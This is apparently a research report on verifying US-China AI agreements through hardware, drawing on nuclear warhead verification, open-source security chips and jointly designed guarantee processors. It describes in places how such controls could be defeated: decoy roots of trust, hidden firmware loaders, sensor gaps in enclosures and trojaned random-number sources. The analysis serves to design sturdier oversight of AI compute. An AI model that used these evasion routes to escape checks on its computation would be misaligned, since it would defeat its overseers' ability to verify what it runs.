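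In computer simulations with 367 detectors, a final count of 1,000 was enough to reveal whether a large amount of material had been removed or replaced. Detecting smaller changes requires higher counts. Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the principle in a laboratory by using the method to distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but they did not test it on a nuclear weapon.

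Peter Marleau of Sandia objected that an inspector would find the Princeton design's result hard to trust, because the host would have to control the template, the loading and the detectors. His team's alternative, CONFIDANTE, compares two objects directly. *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (R&D World, 2017), an article written by Sandia, describes how it works.

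A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of holes on one half and the inverse pattern on the other. When identical objects are on opposite sides, a decrease in neutrons from one offsets each increase from the other, so the total rate stays constant. The inspector can watch the data live and perhaps run the measurement.

CONFIDANTE matched two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide at Livermore, and in a second test the signals from two different objects did not cancel out. But if the objects are slightly misaligned, their outlines may appear in the data. Marleau suggested reducing the data to one number that nobody could turn back into an image. Both sides would then have to trust whatever reduces the data, which would itself be a small information barrier.

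### Encryption with a sheet of metal

Researchers at MIT encrypt the measurement physically, with a sheet of metal whose composition or thickness only the host knows. A beam passes through both the sheet and the warhead. An inspector can compare two warheads behind the same sheet, but cannot work out what either contains without knowing how much the sheet absorbed. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes the MIT scientist Scott Kemp calling one version "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". That claim is too strong, because the inspector still has to be sure that the reference warhead is real and that the detector works as claimed.

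Kowitt and colleagues addressed the second problem by combining a secret sheet with a barrier that has no software. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, mostly big enough to handle with tweezers. Inspectors could X-ray the parts, cut them open or test them one at a time. Only 15 carry the raw signal.

The device times neutrons as they travel about two metres to a detector, with slower ones arriving later. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of one energy, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the source fires. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds and, for comparison, those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, few of which uranium absorbs. The more uranium-235 there is, the lower the ratio of the first count to the second.

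In the test, the ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The gap is about six times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the samples were simple sheets and plates, and Kowitt and colleagues have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the neutron source.

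They also suggest that the inspector supply *n* copies of the equipment and the host destroy all but two. They put the chance that a malicious change goes undetected at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 2.2 percent for ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies are the two that survive. If one altered copy is enough, as it may be for spying, the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20 percent for ten copies.

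### Why did no treaty adopt them?

The nearest precedent is a very crude measurement of armed missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). At Soviet missile bases, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from missiles inside their launch canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the neutron pattern would show which missile was inside.

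Reinhardt and colleagues note that the later treaties START and New START used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects were not nuclear. New START expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues wrote that year that no state had yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

Politics partly explains why information barriers were not adopted. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, observe that demand for verification has risen and fallen. START had detailed inspection rules in 1991, its 2002 successor had none, and New START brought them back in 2010. Because no treaty called for information barriers, their lack of adoption is weak evidence that governments tried them and found them untrustworthy.

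Fuller reported in 2010 that very few warhead-monitoring devices had gone beyond the prototype stage, and that even fewer had been through any country's certification process. He called authentication "the major unresolved issue" and said that demonstrating a workable method that had passed independent review would be a breakthrough.

Recent writing on AI verification sometimes goes further and cites a review for the claim that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. The closest match is Yan and Glaser's review, but its 2014 conference version does not contain that statement. It describes fears of hidden trapdoors and leaks as "serious obstacles" to adopting information barriers. Kowitt and colleagues cite the 2015 journal version for a narrower point, that inspectors cannot currently rule out undeclared circuits among millions of tiny transistors. The experiments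 on finding trojans in chips, among other evidence, support this point well. The broader claim may be true, but it should not rest on this review.

### What would work for AI?

Joint design, small outputs and simple parts would also help with verification modules, though they suit analogue sensors best. A meter that reports whether a data centre's power use stayed below an agreed limit would be no harder to build than MIT's neutron counter, and engineers from both states could check every component.

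Power use reveals little about what the chips are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation, whereas plutonium emits gamma rays that identify it.

To learn more, an inspector would need the data passing between chips, which is far larger than a neutron count. A photograph of the MIT counter shows 11,699 neutrons, a number that fits in 14 bits. One Nvidia H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Even if a 6502 could read a byte on every tick of a one-megahertz clock, it would need more than ten days to read one second of that traffic.

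The analysis also has to change as AI software changes. MIT's circuit is easy to trust partly because nobody can reprogram it, and measuring something new means physically altering it. A verification module for AI would probably have to be programmable, so the two states would have to approve each new version of its software. Baker and colleagues expect much of the analysis to take place on small clusters of computers that both sides guard. One problem they list as unsolved is confirming from the intercepted data that the chips ran only the declared work. The guarded clusters would also need powerful processors, which nobody can inspect as thoroughly as a 6502.

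A simple pass or fail would still protect the host's secrets, but less completely than in a warhead inspection, because the device would keep reporting. One result a second adds up to about 31.5 million bits a year. A trojan could not use all of those bits to leak secrets without causing suspicious failures, but a secret key may be only 256 bits long. Reporting once a day would limit the total to 365 bits a year, though the inspector would learn about violations later.

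Zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for now as a way to verify the training of a leading AI model, though they might seem to suit AI better than warheads because cryptographers invented them for digital information. A host could in principle prove that it had run a permitted program without showing the program or its data, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. The proof would also cover only the work that the host declared, so the inspector would need another way to find out whether the chips had done anything else.

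Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips to ones that nuclear arms control has managed before. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and that each grew out of a weaker one. This is a good reason for states to start with a limited system and improve it. But those systems relied on satellites, seismic sensors, counting and fairly simple measurements. None depended on an information barrier that both sides trusted to process secret data, so their success does not show that such a device would work for AI.

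## Does an open-source design remove the need to trust the designer?

The 1975 processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead experiment was attractive partly because anyone can look up its design. Open-source hardware projects offer something similar for modern security chips by publishing the code that describes the circuit. A rival state could study this code before accepting a verification module, which removes some of the need to trust the designer. But the code does not prove what the factory actually made, and somebody still has to sign the firmware.

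### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust. A consortium led by Google has been developing it since 2018, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, maintains the code, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first commercial chip, called Earl Grey. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that by March 2026 the chip was in Chromebook laptops on sale, and that Google expected to have it in its data centres later that year. The American company Rivos had also produced a root of trust based on a second OpenTitan design, Darjeeling.

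The public code covers the digital circuits, and the documentation and tests are public too. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL freeze*, Earl Grey has 34 blocks, including encryption circuits and the small processor core Ibex, for which Dorschel and colleagues later designed a backdoor. OpenTitan reports more than 446,000 lines of design and test code, so a state would need a sizeable team to review it properly.

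OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes what happens when the chip starts:

1. The chip runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can update after manufacture. The program contains public keys belonging to the "Silicon Creator", the company that originally set up the chip, and uses them to check the signature on the next program.
2. That program, the ROM extension, checks the owner's signature on the owner's first program. It then derives the chip's secret keys and can sign an attestation.
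3. The owner's program runs and loads whatever the owner has added.

If the signatures are wrong, the chip does not start.

Caliptra does a similar job inside a larger chip, such as a data centre processor. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, publishes Caliptra's circuit code and firmware. The Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* describes a start-up sequence in which a separate controller on the same chip sets and locks the security settings, waits until Caliptra is ready, and then signals it to load its firmware. Caliptra checks the firmware's signature and records its measurements.

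Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra. The agreement covered future products, so it does not show that any particular AI chip contains Caliptra. Google mentioned in its 2026 announcement that engineers are adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra, but did not name a chip that uses Caliptra.

### Who signs an open chip's firmware?

Google says that an OpenTitan chip can pass to a new owner, who then has full control over when to update it. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the Silicon Creator or the current owner can endorse the next owner. But the new owner gains control only of the programs that run after the ROM extension. The Silicon Creator still signs the ROM extension itself, and no owner can replace the creator's keys.

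This should concern a government, even if it may not concern a laptop buyer, because the creator can restrict a signature to chips with particular identity numbers. A dishonest creator could sign a malicious ROM extension for a single chip in a Chinese data centre, while every other customer ran the published version. The chip's attestation keys depend partly on the ROM extension, so they would normally change and reveal the substitution. However, they also depend on secret values that the creator supplies during manufacture. If the creator had kept copies of these values, it could in principle work out the old keys.

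A treaty that used OpenTitan would have to specify who acts as Silicon Creator. If Google had that role, China could read the whole digital design but would still depend on an American company's signature.

### From published code to a finished chip

Design software converts the circuit code into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout. Flashbots notes that this software is closed and can cost millions of dollars a year. The layout also depends on the factory's process design kit, a library of cells and rules that is usually confidential, so the factory makes its masks from a file that the public has not seen.

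| Part of an OpenTitan chip | What is public | What a rival still has to check or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits | Code, documentation and tests | That the code contains no disguised backdoor |
| Start-up firmware | Code | That the chip contains the same program, and that the signer is honest |
| Clocks, attack sensors and random-number source | A description of how they connect to the rest | The supplier's circuit |
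| Memory and power circuits | How the digital circuits use them | The factory's or supplier's circuit |
| Layout and masks | Little or nothing | That they match the public code |

The random-number source is probably the most worrying closed part. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, one analog block supplies the chip's clocks, random numbers and attack sensors, and Nuvoton controls most of the block's protective measures. lowRISC confirms that the analog, memory and power circuits needed to build an OpenTitan chip are proprietary and typically closed. The public circuits test and process the random numbers, but numbers can pass such tests and still be predictable to whoever designed their source, as Becker and colleagues showed with their doping trojan. That designer could therefore guess the chip's keys even if its 34 digital blocks were flawless.

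The project does not claim to be fully open. Its co-founder Dominic Rizzo told Electronic Design's *Open for Business* that it opens as much as is feasible. Certification discourages openness. Flashbots points out that the Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating secure hardware, rewards companies for keeping their designs confidential.

Engineers can make a fully open chip if they use old manufacturing technology. When Flashbots wrote about this, the most advanced process with an open design kit was at 130 nanometres. Flashbots estimated that the same chip could cost 20 times as much to make at 130 nanometres as at 28, with a five- to tenfold difference in power or speed. Two governments might accept these drawbacks for a small verification module, especially since larger features are easier to image when checking for backdoors. But larger features are also easier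 for a host to probe for secret keys, so the chip may be less resistant to tampering.

Huang, who developed the infrared method for photographing chips, compromised by making his 22-nanometre security chip "mostly open", as bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes it. In Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, he argues that the world cannot wait for fully open factory kits, and that everything on his chip that can compute on data is available for inspection. This compromise is sensible, but it would not be enough for a verification module if the closed part supplied the random numbers for the module's keys.

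Huang has also suggested using the public code to limit how much a factory could hide. Engineers would calculate the maximum number of transistors that could fit in each area of the chip. If the published circuit already needed nearly all of them, a large trojan would not fit. As Flashbots acknowledges, nobody has yet developed the proofs this would require, and the smallest trojans would still fit.

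### Why clean source code can produce a dirty product

Even if every part of a design were public, the software that translates it could add a backdoor. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

1. Thompson changes a compiler so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the change.
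2. He adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. He compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But when somebody compiles the clean compiler source with the doctored compiler, the new compiler also contains both tricks, and reading the source code will not reveal them.

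A real attack in 2024 had a similar result by simpler means. Somebody planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool that many Linux systems use. The public code repository contained the payload, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release packages. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

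A good defence against Thompson's trick, proposed by the American computer scientist David Wheeler, is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler does not contain the trick and always produces identical output from identical input, the final program should match it bit for bit. For verification firmware, one compiler could be American and the other Chinese, so the trick would go undetected only if both contained it.

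This works less well for circuits. Two design programs will produce different layouts from the same code, and Baker and colleagues note that even one program may give different results on two runs. It is more promising to have a separate program work out the circuit from the layout and prove that it performs the same logic as the public code. Chip companies already use such software, and each state could write its own. Inspectors would also have to look for analog additions, such as the stored charge that triggers A2, because these have no counterpart in digital code.

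An attacker may not need to alter the design software. In 2025 Flavien Solt and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich showed that circuit code that looks harmless to a reader can exploit existing bugs in open-source design tools, causing them to produce a circuit with a backdoor.

### What can a mathematical proof establish?

Testing covers only the situations engineers try. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a precise specification in every situation the proof covers.

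The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls what parts of a computer's memory each program may use. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. They spent about 20 person-years on the proof and the methods behind it. At first the proof assumed the compiler was correct. Later work showed that the compiled program matches the C code for one type of processor, so a doctored compiler could no longer add a backdoor there without breaking the proof.

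seL4's proof still assumes that the processor behaves as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let ordinary programs read protected memory. seL4 needed a new defence on affected processors, although its proof contained no error. A proof about program logic also does not rule out a secret key leaking through power use, or a laser making the chip skip an instruction. Flashbots notes that existing tools can check a public circuit for some defences against leakage, but the finished chip may leak in ways the tools do not model.

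A proof can also miss a flaw in the specification itself. Suppose the two states agree that a module will sign a compliance report only if its counter is below 1,000, but forget to require that the counter keep its value through a restart. The host could do 900 units of work, restart the module and do another 900, and a proof that the module meets its specification would still be valid.

Baker and colleagues consider formal verification labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems, though they expect AI to reduce the labour involved. They also suggest that an operating system built only for verification could be much smaller than Linux. This favours a module with a narrow job over an AI chip that has to run almost anything.

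### Could the open block be a decoy?

Shavit recommends that AI chip designers use open-source roots of trust because a distrustful inspector could then examine the design and confirm that it has no backdoors. This would be a clear improvement on Nvidia's closed security processors. But the open-source root of trust could still be the decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about.

A Huawei AI chip could contain a perfect copy of OpenTitan that checks the approved firmware at start-up and signs an accurate report about it. A hidden controller elsewhere on the chip could then load different firmware into the circuits that do the AI work. The inspector would have a valid signature from an uncompromised root of trust, but for firmware that those circuits are not running.

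Inspectors could respond by tracing the connections. The root of trust should control when the AI circuits start, which memory they read their instructions from, and who can use the debugging ports. Inspectors could delayer these areas in a sample of chips and compare them with the design. It is fairly easy to show that a connection exists, but much harder to show that there is no second route to the same memory, because that route could begin anywhere on the chip.

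The host could also encrypt its declared AI program so that only the root of trust can release the key. A chip that ignored its root of trust could not run that program, but it could still run an undeclared program that the host had never encrypted.

The most convincing reply is to put the open device where data has to pass through it. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor in that position. A cheat could turn it into a decoy only by giving the AI chip another connection to the outside, and inspectors could look for one without imaging billions of transistors. The AI chip could still hide information in traffic that looks legitimate, so the processor would have to analyse that traffic well.

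An AI chip with a fully open design would not need a separate trusted block, but no such chip is close to being competitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites OpenTitan as a precedent for mutual confidence in hardware, but notes that open processors perform far worse than leading AI chips.

### What have outside reviewers found?

Reviewers have found many mistakes in open designs. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich presented Cascade, a program that generates complicated tests for processors, and reported 37 new bugs in open-source RISC-V designs, some with security consequences. (RISC-V is a free set of basic instructions, and any company can build processors that run them.) Because the code was public, the researchers could trace each bug to its cause without asking the designers for permission.

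An outside laboratory has also tested OpenTitan's physical security. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how the German laboratory attacked engineering samples and production chips by exposing the silicon, measuring leakage and using lasers to disturb the processor, memory and encryption circuits. The work led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. But the laboratory worked with Google and lowRISC, and it has not said publicly which weaknesses it found. The laboratory's test tools are open source, so a Chinese laboratory could buy a Chromebook and try to reproduce the attacks on its OpenTitan chip, which would give Beijing better evidence than Fraunhofer's assurance.

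Publishing a chip's design does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws quickly. T-Head, the chip subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, published code for a version of its C910 processor in 2021. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany reported GhostWrite, a flaw in the commercial C910 that let any program write to any part of the computer's memory. They found it by running the same instructions on several companies' processors and comparing the results, which does not require source code. The Linux operating system has had far more readers than any open chip, yet Baker and colleagues note that people found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few recent years.

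These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find mistakes in open designs, but weaker evidence that they would find a backdoor. A bug usually makes a processor misbehave in some test, whereas a trojan with a rare trigger does not. If reviewers found a deliberate flaw, they might mistake it for an accident, but the states could remove it either way.

### RISC-V and American objections

Chinese engineers are heavily involved in open hardware. The RISC-V instruction set began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. Alibaba designs RISC-V processors, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences lead the development of XiangShan, an open-source, high-performance one. OpenTitan's Ibex core also uses RISC-V, so Chinese and American engineers already have much of the knowledge they would need to review it.

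RISC-V is only a specification, and a company can use it in a closed chip. A Chinese RISC-V processor is therefore no easier for the United States to inspect than any other Chinese processor unless its designer publishes the circuit design.

The organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about political disruption. In 2023 American lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V with China, arguing that Beijing was using open collaboration to get around export controls and build up its own chip industry. The organisation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, replied that RISC-V was a public standard like Ethernet or USB, and that restrictions would slow innovation. In April 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was reviewing the risks.

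The lawmakers' main worry was that openness would help China make better chips, not that RISC-V contained a backdoor. An open verification module would help China less, since it would need neither high speed nor advanced manufacturing. US export rules also generally exempt published technology, so Chinese engineers can read OpenTitan's code today. The rules could still hinder private work on the unpublished parts, such as the random-number source and the layout, which are the parts a Chinese reviewer would most need to see.

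## Could rival states design and manufacture the hardware together?

Two rival states could design a chip together and then watch each other manufacture it, whereas a state reviewing a company's published design can only check choices already made. Petrie and colleagues described a detailed proposal of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in 2025 in work for ARIA, a British government research funder.

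### How a FlexHEG device would work

The guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world, would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the chip and its memory. It could encrypt the chip's data, count its operations and sign statements about them.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 operations, and a host uses 10,000 chips for one run. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, and the processors send each other signed totals. The inspector gets a single signed statement that the run stayed below the limit, without seeing the exact count, the code or the data. If anyone tries to open an enclosure, its sensors make the device erase its keys, so it can't sign any more statements. States could also choose to have the device ruin the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

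An inspector trusted by both states could look at everything and report only whether the host had complied. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector all major powers would accept, so they want the device to check compliance instead. They want its design to be open source, auditable and secure even against governments, because both sides would have to trust it. The states would also have to agree on who may approve changes to the device's rules.

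If most leading AI chips had the same guarantee processor, one backdoor could affect data centres in both countries. That shared risk would not necessarily discourage sabotage. A backdoor like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG works only for whoever knows a secret number, so its designer could plant it and still feel safe.

### Justifying every choice to a rival

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with existing technology as an interim standard, but they doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough for long. Chip companies hurry to release products and usually design them to withstand weaker attackers than a rival state. The companies may also tie the security functions closely to their other proprietary circuits, which would make those functions hard for other manufacturers to copy.

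Open-source designs such as OpenTitan avoid much of this, and Aarne and Petrie think a detailed international review could probably settle most remaining doubts. But a very suspicious state might still accept only a design it helped create from the beginning.

In a joint design, engineers have to show that what they propose serves the agreed purpose better than the alternatives. If they cannot, the other side may suspect a hidden motive and insist on something else. Under this rule, reviewers of Dual_EC_DRBG would have asked where its unexplained point *Q* came from, and could have rejected it if nobody gave a good answer.

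However, a good justification does not prove good intentions. In 2014 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed that someone who wants an elliptic curve with a rare weakness can keep trying reasonable-sounding procedures until one produces it. A state could also know of an attack that its partner has not discovered, as IBM and the NSA did when IBM was designing DES in the 1970s. Its engineers could then give good reasons for the one design that their intelligence service can break.

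Rival states have a simple way to choose a constant without trusting each other. Each side picks a random number and publishes a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to make the constant. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose honestly. But engineers can't make most design choices for a chip or an enclosure at random.

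### Why the enclosure needs joint work most

Aarne and Petrie think states could probably adapt existing firmware and processor logic, because engineers can check these against a written specification and sometimes prove that they match it. Physical security is a less mature science, and no proof can cover every drill, laser, chemical and temperature that an attacker might try. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect hidden weaknesses to be harder to spot in an enclosure, and think existing enclosures are more likely to be inadequate for a treaty.

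An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let power and data connections in and a lot of heat out, since an Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts. A designer could leave a gap in the sensors near one of these openings and present it as a compromise for cooling. Someone who knew about the gap might then reach the chip and copy its keys without triggering the sensors.

The host would have the most use for such a gap, because the devices are in its own buildings. In a reciprocal treaty, both states would host devices with the same enclosure design, so a state that planted a gap would risk its rival finding and using it, whereas nobody can use a Dual_EC backdoor without the secret number. This gives both states a stronger reason to be honest about the enclosure than about the cryptography. They might still hold back their best ideas, since militaries use similar methods to protect weapons and encryption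 equipment.

### Watching the factory

A sound design is little use if the factory alters it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body, the main member states or both could oversee production:

1. Locks on the factory's machines allow them to make only the agreed design, unless a representative of the international body authorises a different one.
2. Each bloc keeps someone on site at all times, and security cameras record the work. The factory restricts access and checks its staff for links to intelligence agencies.
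3. Each production line sends its processors to randomly chosen testing sites, where an organisation other than the manufacturer tests every one.
4. Tamper-evident packaging protects the parts whenever they move between sites.
5. Laboratories examine a small random sample of finished devices more closely, and tamper with them to check that they disable themselves.
6. Each customer receives a random mix of devices.

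Randomly assigning processors to testing sites is cheap and works well against a corrupt tester. Suppose an attacker has bribed one of four sites. A single processor with a trojan has a one in four chance of going to that site, but the chance that ten would all go there is less than one in a million. The honest sites would still have to recognise the trojan.

The locks and the staff checks would be harder to get right. The locks would have to cover every mask and machine setting, since the trojan that Becker and colleagues designed needed only a change in doping. Both states would also have to trust whoever made the locks. Observers cannot see inside a sealed machine, and each bloc would need about five people to keep one on site around the clock. The best evidence of staff links to intelligence agencies is in the agencies' own files, and the United States and China would not accept each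 other's word about those files.

Aarne and Petrie also want the procedures to be public. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would be allowed to try to sabotage production and rewarded if they succeeded. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but an agency that found a serious one might prefer to keep it secret and use it.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to defeat several largely independent safeguards to get a doctored chip through, which they think would be extremely difficult even for a few chips. That is plausible, but nobody has tested the whole system. It is easier to accept their more modest claim that even imperfect oversight would probably make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system. None of this would stop a backdoor in the agreed design.

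### Export law, trade secrets and shared blueprints

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If an Nvidia engineer explains controlled chip technology to a visiting Chinese engineer in California, that counts as an export to China. Huawei and SMIC are also on the US Entity List, so American companies need a licence to give them almost any unpublished American technology.

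Governments can make exceptions to export controls. In 2022 the US Commerce Department let American companies share some technology, including some for encryption, with companies on its Entity List while they write technical standards together. A treaty could include a similar exception for the verification module.

But the United States is tightening its controls on AI chips. On 16 November 2026, days before a summit with China, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

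Companies would have to share secrets too. Nvidia and Huawei would each need to explain how their AI chips exchange data, so that engineers could put the guarantee processor in between. The guarantee processor would have to keep up with a very fast AI chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has worked out how much it would slow that chip down. A faster guarantee processor would probably need newer manufacturing technology, which is under stricter export controls and makes chips that are harder for inspectors to image.

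Joint design would also give both states a complete plan of the device's defences. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar objection to publishing the oversight procedures. They reply that the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent reviewers. The same is true of the enclosure, but a host with the plans could practise on spare units. Designers could make this practice less useful by giving each unit a different random pattern of sensor wires, so that a method that worked on one unit might fail on the next.

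Rival states have designed hardware together. American and Soviet engineers developed the docking system that joined an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft in 1975, and each country built its own half. This shows that engineers can cooperate when their governments want them to, although in this case neither side had a reason to sabotage a mechanism that its own crew depended on.

### Would a neutral factory or laboratory help?

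A factory in the United States or China would give the host state obvious advantages. Taiwan has the most experience making advanced chips, but Beijing claims the island and would probably object to any arrangement that treated it as a separate country.

Other candidates are not clearly neutral either. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, in which they promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel, which all have chip factories. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed, exclusive groupings. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

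Even a neutral government could not guarantee a neutral factory, as the secret ownership of Crypto AG in Switzerland showed. An advanced factory anywhere would also depend on foreign machines, many of them American, Dutch or Japanese. A neutral country would therefore be useful mainly as a place where both states could watch production on equal terms. Under Aarne and Petrie's fallback, each bloc would supply its own processor for the same device, so the blocs would not need to rely on a single factory.

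**Certification by a neutral laboratory**, which would check the hardware against a standard, is easier to arrange but leaves more doubts unresolved. About 30 countries, including the United States but not China, recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria, but generally only at lower levels of assurance. Even friendly governments therefore do not fully rely on each other's testing for the most sensitive products. Washington and Beijing would surely want to run their own tests as well. A neutral laboratory could still help to resolve disputes, and smaller states without their own chip laboratories could use its results.

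### Is it enough for tampering to leave traces?

Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that can withstand attacks by governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard against governments, and that for companies and criminal groups it would be enough to make cheating cost more than compliance.

The paper compares this with nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot physically stop a state from removing plutonium from a declared facility, but it uses seals, cameras and inspections to detect removal. If the plutonium is in a form that a state could quickly use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms within a month.

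The comparison works well for a host that wants to hide a large training run. According to the paper, even a government with excellent laboratories could not realistically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Opening more devices would also leave more traces for inspectors to find. However, inspections would have to be frequent, since a training run may last only a few months.

Tamper-evidence works less well against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful AI model, and finding a broken seal afterwards would not get the model back. Tamper-evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for checking limits on training, but not for protecting the host's most valuable secrets.

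The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Aarne and Petrie accept that the first enclosures would not be perfectly secure and want random inspections for signs of tampering. To make these inspections possible, an international body would keep a register of who owns each device and preferably where it is. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices could also record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps.

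### Years of development and no working prototype

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 proposals into four levels of readiness and put FlexHEG's verification functions on the third, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

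The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get enough of these chips into use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A joint project would probably take longer, because its engineers would have to justify each choice to a rival.

The paper also warns that the chance to impose hardware rules may not last. Few companies can make advanced chips today, and the rules will be harder to impose if manufacturing spreads. This is a bigger problem for a government that wants to force the device on unwilling buyers than for two states that have agreed to use it, since each state could order its own manufacturers to comply. But more factories would mean more places to make unregistered chips in secret.

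### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced the next day that the dialogue would continue and that the countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions verification.

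VOA reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet operating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems. Shared tests could help them judge how dangerous a model is, but would not show what another country's chips are computing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

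As of early December 2026, verification technology does not appear to be on the official agenda. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the US and China might agree to notify each other of incidents but did not expect them to discuss cooperation on technology. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

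Researchers have made more progress than officials. On 24 November, Chinese and Western academics published a paper on how the United States and China could check each other's commitments on AI safety. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what such verification could achieve and its limits.

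## Can shared keys and joint custody stop either side from misusing the device?

Two states that built a verification module together would still have to decide who may open its cabinet, change its software or use it to stop a chip. Dual-key control requires both sides to consent to such actions, through physical locks or digital signatures. It can stop one state from misusing the device's normal controls, but not from using a hidden way around them.

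### Two locks, two seals and shared instruments

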